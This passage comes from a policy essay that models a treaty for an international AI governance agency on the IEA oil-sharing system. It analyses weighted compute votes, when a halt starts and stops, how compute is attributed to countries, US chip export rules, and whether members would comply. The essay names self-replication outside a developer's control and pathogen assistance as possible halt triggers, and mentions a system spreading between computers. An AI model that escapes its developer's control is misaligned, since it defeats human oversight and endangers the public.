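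The next table shows how many other members A and B would need on their side to avoid a halt if all 30 voted. The last column gives the number without the compute votes, using the same percentages.

| How the halt starts and stops | Partners needed with compute votes | Partners needed with equal votes only |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must approve it | 0 | 11 |
| A finding starts it and a majority can stop it | 13 | 16 |
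| A finding starts it and only the special majority can stop it | 21 | 21 |

Abolishing the compute votes would raise the number of partners from 0 to 11. Keeping them and changing the default would raise it to 13, or to 21 if stopping the halt also takes a special majority. The default therefore matters more here than the weights. In the last row the weights make no difference, because A and B would fall short of the required number of countries long before they fell short of the required votes.

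The voting weights would still matter through their effect on the agency's staff. A and B could block any budget that paid for a strong evaluation team, and a weak team would make fewer findings. Without a finding, a member that wanted a halt would need a majority under Article 21, and A and B could block that too. An agency that relied on findings would therefore have to protect its staff from the governments with the most reason to prevent findings.

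The default also has a drawback. Every member of the IEA uses oil and has to cut consumption when the group measures start. In the AI agency, the eight members with almost no compute could keep a mistaken halt going while giving up very little themselves.

### Whether staff could measure the danger

The IEA's group trigger is a loss of 7% of oil supply, which officials can estimate in barrels, but there is no such unit for the danger from an AI system. Belfield explains that governments use training compute as a substitute because they often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated. Ansari notes that the compute used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, while the European Union's threshold stays fixed. After three years of such growth, a threshold set at the size of the largest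 training run would cover runs a sixty-fourth the size of the largest run at that time.

The best reply is that an AI agency's founders could agree on a list of events instead of a single number, such as a system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, or helping novices make a dangerous pathogen in a supervised test. The staff would have to establish that one of these events had happened, but the oil trigger also depends on the Secretariat's judgement.

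This reply is only partly convincing. Officials who disagree about an oil loss can compare shipping and stock figures, but experts who accept the same test result can still disagree about what the system would do outside the test. A list also covers only the dangers people foresaw when they wrote it, and requiring a majority vote to add a new one would bring back A and B's veto.

A chip shortage would be easier to measure, though the 7% rule would need changing. A country that stops receiving oil must use less or draw on stocks, but when a chip factory closes, the chips already in data centres keep working and users lose only growth in capacity. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if all deliveries stopped, capacity would be 7% below its expected path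 after about three weeks.

The oil treaty's base period, four quarters with a one-quarter delay, would cause worse trouble. If compute use grew as fast as capacity, average use over that period would be about 43% of current use. A country allowed 93% of that average would have to cut its current use by about 60%. The agency would have to measure the shortage against a forecast instead, which governments would dispute.

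### Whether heavy users would want the power used

Large oil consumers mostly wanted the IEA to be able to act. Under the sharing system, they gave up some of their oil in other countries' emergencies and could expect help in their own. Heavy users of compute would get no similar help in return for accepting a halt. Member A would have to switch off the most chips and would lose the most business, and its 60 compute votes would help it block a halt.

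The problem is worst when the danger comes from A. B and 24 others would have to vote for the halt, as for any measure A opposed. If the danger came from B and A wanted to stop it, A could pass the halt with the votes of about half the small members. The rule makes it much easier to act against the second-largest user than against the largest, even though the largest is at least as likely to have built the dangerous system.

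A good reply is that a government's interests differ from those of its AI companies. A's citizens would suffer from a disaster too. A may also keep building only because it fears that B will not stop, and a halt that binds both could suit A better than a race. A would then have the same reason to want a common rule as the oil importers had when they bid against each other in 1973.

A narrow halt would also hurt A less than its share of compute implies. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories, so an order to stop only their largest training runs could leave most of A's chips running. But this also weakens the case for weighting votes by compute, because a count of all compute would do little to show which country was creating the danger.

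Some oil-consuming countries expected to lose from sharing, which complicates the comparison with compute. Norway stayed outside the sharing system because it expected to lose. The founders dealt with reluctant members by letting the emergency measures start without a vote.

### Whose compute counts

Most oil consumption is easy to assign to the country where people burn the oil. Compute is much harder to assign because a chip can be in one country, belong to a company from another and be used by a customer in a third.

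For example, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed International as a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, some of them in Malaysia. The votes for the Malaysian data centres would go to Malaysia if compute were counted by location and to China if it were counted by customer. If Megaspeed owns the chips, a count by owner would give the votes to Singapore.

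In November 2026 the United States issued an export rule that depends on who a data centre's customers are. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) covers advanced chips for data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau, which runs American export controls, had already applied the headquarters test to chips that such companies bought, according to its May guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

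The rule also sets how much computing power counts and for what purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule counts data centres that pool their work as one, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers and social media users. Another part of the rule still depends on location. It requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

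Even one government's rule needs several tests, so one could object that "compute use" is too vague to base votes on. The best answer is to choose the definition that fits the power being voted on. In a shortage, customers go without compute, so votes on sharing it should follow the customer. The agency could define a country's use as the number of calculations that AI chips perform in a year for customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there, wherever the chips are.

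Location is the better measure for a halt, because the local government can send inspectors and cut off the electricity. But Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor its presence on a country's territory is enough to establish government control. Counts by headquarters and by location can also differ widely. Swiss companies hold nine of the AI supply chain positions recorded in the report, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four.

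Whether compute is counted by location or by owner can decide who has a veto. Suppose that 14 of the 20 small users each get their only compute vote from a data centre owned by a company from A. A has 60 compute votes if compute is counted by location, but 74 if it is counted by owner, just enough to block every majority alone.

Nobody publishes the figures that the customer definition needs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company that owns the chips, and it does not cover where the chips are located. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the compute they use, so counting by owner credits most of it to their suppliers. The error is smaller in national totals because their main suppliers are also American. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but some of their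 customers were foreign, and public data do not show how much compute those customers used.

Votes would also depend on how compute is measured. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing performance, according to 何, because it relies more on weaker chips. Counting chips could therefore give China nearly twice as many votes as measuring performance. Performance is the better unit because some chips are much more powerful than others. But it measures what chips could do, so it would include idle chips, which use no compute.

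Governments would also have reasons to misreport their compute use. They would exaggerate it to gain votes, or hide it to escape a halt or a share of the cuts. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the data are opaque. Trade records don't solve the problem, because two countries' records of the same trade can conflict. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

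Even honestly reported figures would be badly outdated within a year or two, because capacity is doubling every seven months. Instead of keeping its original figures, as the IEA has, an AI agency would need a formula that recalculated the votes every year without needing anyone's consent.

### Eight days to decide and fifteen to act

Oil importers can wait the 23 days their treaty allows, because they hold reserves and oil already at sea keeps arriving. In an AI emergency, there might be nothing comparable to limit the harm during the wait. After 23 days, a 90-day training run would be about a quarter finished, and a system spreading between computers could have gone almost anywhere.

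An AI agency could keep most of the procedure but start the halt as soon as the staff made a finding. The members would then use the eight days to decide whether to continue it. An operator can shut down a data centre much faster than a shipping company can redirect a tanker, so the 15 days for carrying out the decision are unnecessary. As under the oil treaty, governments would have to pass any necessary laws beforehand.

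A mistaken halt of eight days would lose about 2% of a year's calculations on the affected chips. That loss sounds tolerable for a training run, which can resume from a saved copy. A halt could do much more harm to a hospital or a power grid that depended on an AI system, so the immediate order should probably exempt some uses, although every exemption would create a way to evade the order.

Even a government acting alone does not always move this fast. The American rule on remote access came into force on 19 November, three days after the Bureau filed it. But data centres that already served the customers in question got 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. This suggests that cutting off existing users is harder than refusing new ones, although the Bureau was dealing with a commercial practice and an emergency halt might go faster.

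Twenty-three days would be quick enough for sharing chips, because existing chips would keep running while governments argued about the new ones. Members could also share compute without shipping anything, because a data centre in one country can sell time to users in another over the internet.

### Whether compute can be stored

IEA members have met every shortage since 1991 mainly with stored oil. Nobody can store computing time, but chips can be kept in a warehouse. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong waiting to enter mainland China. The chips were held up by two governments' trade policies rather than kept as an emergency reserve, but they show that a large stockpile is physically possible.

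A reserve of chips would be a poor investment, though. At the growth rate that Emberson reports, a reserve equal to 10% of the world's computing capacity would equal about 3% after a year and less than 1% after two. Stored oil stays useful, but a government that stored new chips would be paying for idle machines as they went out of date.

The oil treaty suggests a better kind of reserve. Under Article 3, in Likumi.lv's text, a country can meet part of its duty with stand-by oil production or with the capacity to switch from oil to other fuels in an emergency. The government must control this capacity and be able to bring the replacement fuel into use within a month. The equivalent for compute would be working chips whose owners had agreed to give them up at short notice. A government could, for example, pay companies for the right to interrupt their advertising systems and give the chips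 to hospitals. Until then, the chips would earn money, and their owners would replace them as they aged.

A halt requires no reserve. Large stockpiles of chips would make a halt harder to enforce, because a government could use them at a site that inspectors did not know about.

### Sharing power and halting power

The oil agency's rule suits a power to share out compute fairly well. Compute use by customer is a reasonable guide to who suffers in a shortage and who has the most to give up, and the agency could define in advance what triggers sharing. Automatic sharing would also keep A's companies from outbidding a small user for new chips.

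Oil consumption in rich countries changes slowly, so a formula based on last year's figures is fair to most of them. But dividing chips by past use would leave a country that was just starting to build data centres with hardly any, and it would fall further behind. An AI agency could set aside a tenth of the supply for newcomers and essential services, much as the European oil scheme of 1973 would have done for countries in difficulty.

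Even so, A might not want to join. If it controls chip exports, as the United States largely does, it can already influence who gets scarce chips without anyone's approval. Like Norway, it would expect to give more help than it received. The agency would have to offer it something else, such as reliable access to factories and materials in other members' territory.

If a majority has to approve a halt, compute votes do harm because they give the two heaviest users a veto. If a finding starts the halt and 23 members are needed to stop it, compute votes hardly affect the outcome, and the members could drop them and avoid a dispute over how to count them. The best argument for keeping them is that A might refuse to join or obey without them.

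### Whether A would obey a vote it lost

The vote would legally bind A, which could leave only after a year's notice. But an agency that copied the oil treaty would have no formal penalties, and A's data centres are on A's territory.

If A ignored a halt that everyone else obeyed, 60% of the members' compute could keep running. A's companies would also gain on their competitors, giving B a strong reason to ignore the halt too. If B alone ignored it, A could respond by cutting off B's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the United States will consider import restrictions and stricter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion of its rule on remote access. Other members have less leverage over A. Those that make chips or chip-making machines could stop selling them to A, but A's existing chips would still work.

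A might obey anyway. Its government might be afraid of the system, and an international order would make it easier for the government to overrule its own companies. If A had written the treaty into its law, its courts could enforce the order against those companies. The vote could also persuade A. When a majority has to approve a halt, A loses only if B and at least 24 others vote against A, and a government that isolated has some reason to think it may be wrong.

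Under the other default, A could lose to eight members with almost no compute. So the rule that makes it hardest for A to block a halt also gives A the least reason to respect one. A short automatic halt might reduce this conflict, since A would accept eight days more readily than an open-ended order. A and B would each still want proof that the other had stopped.
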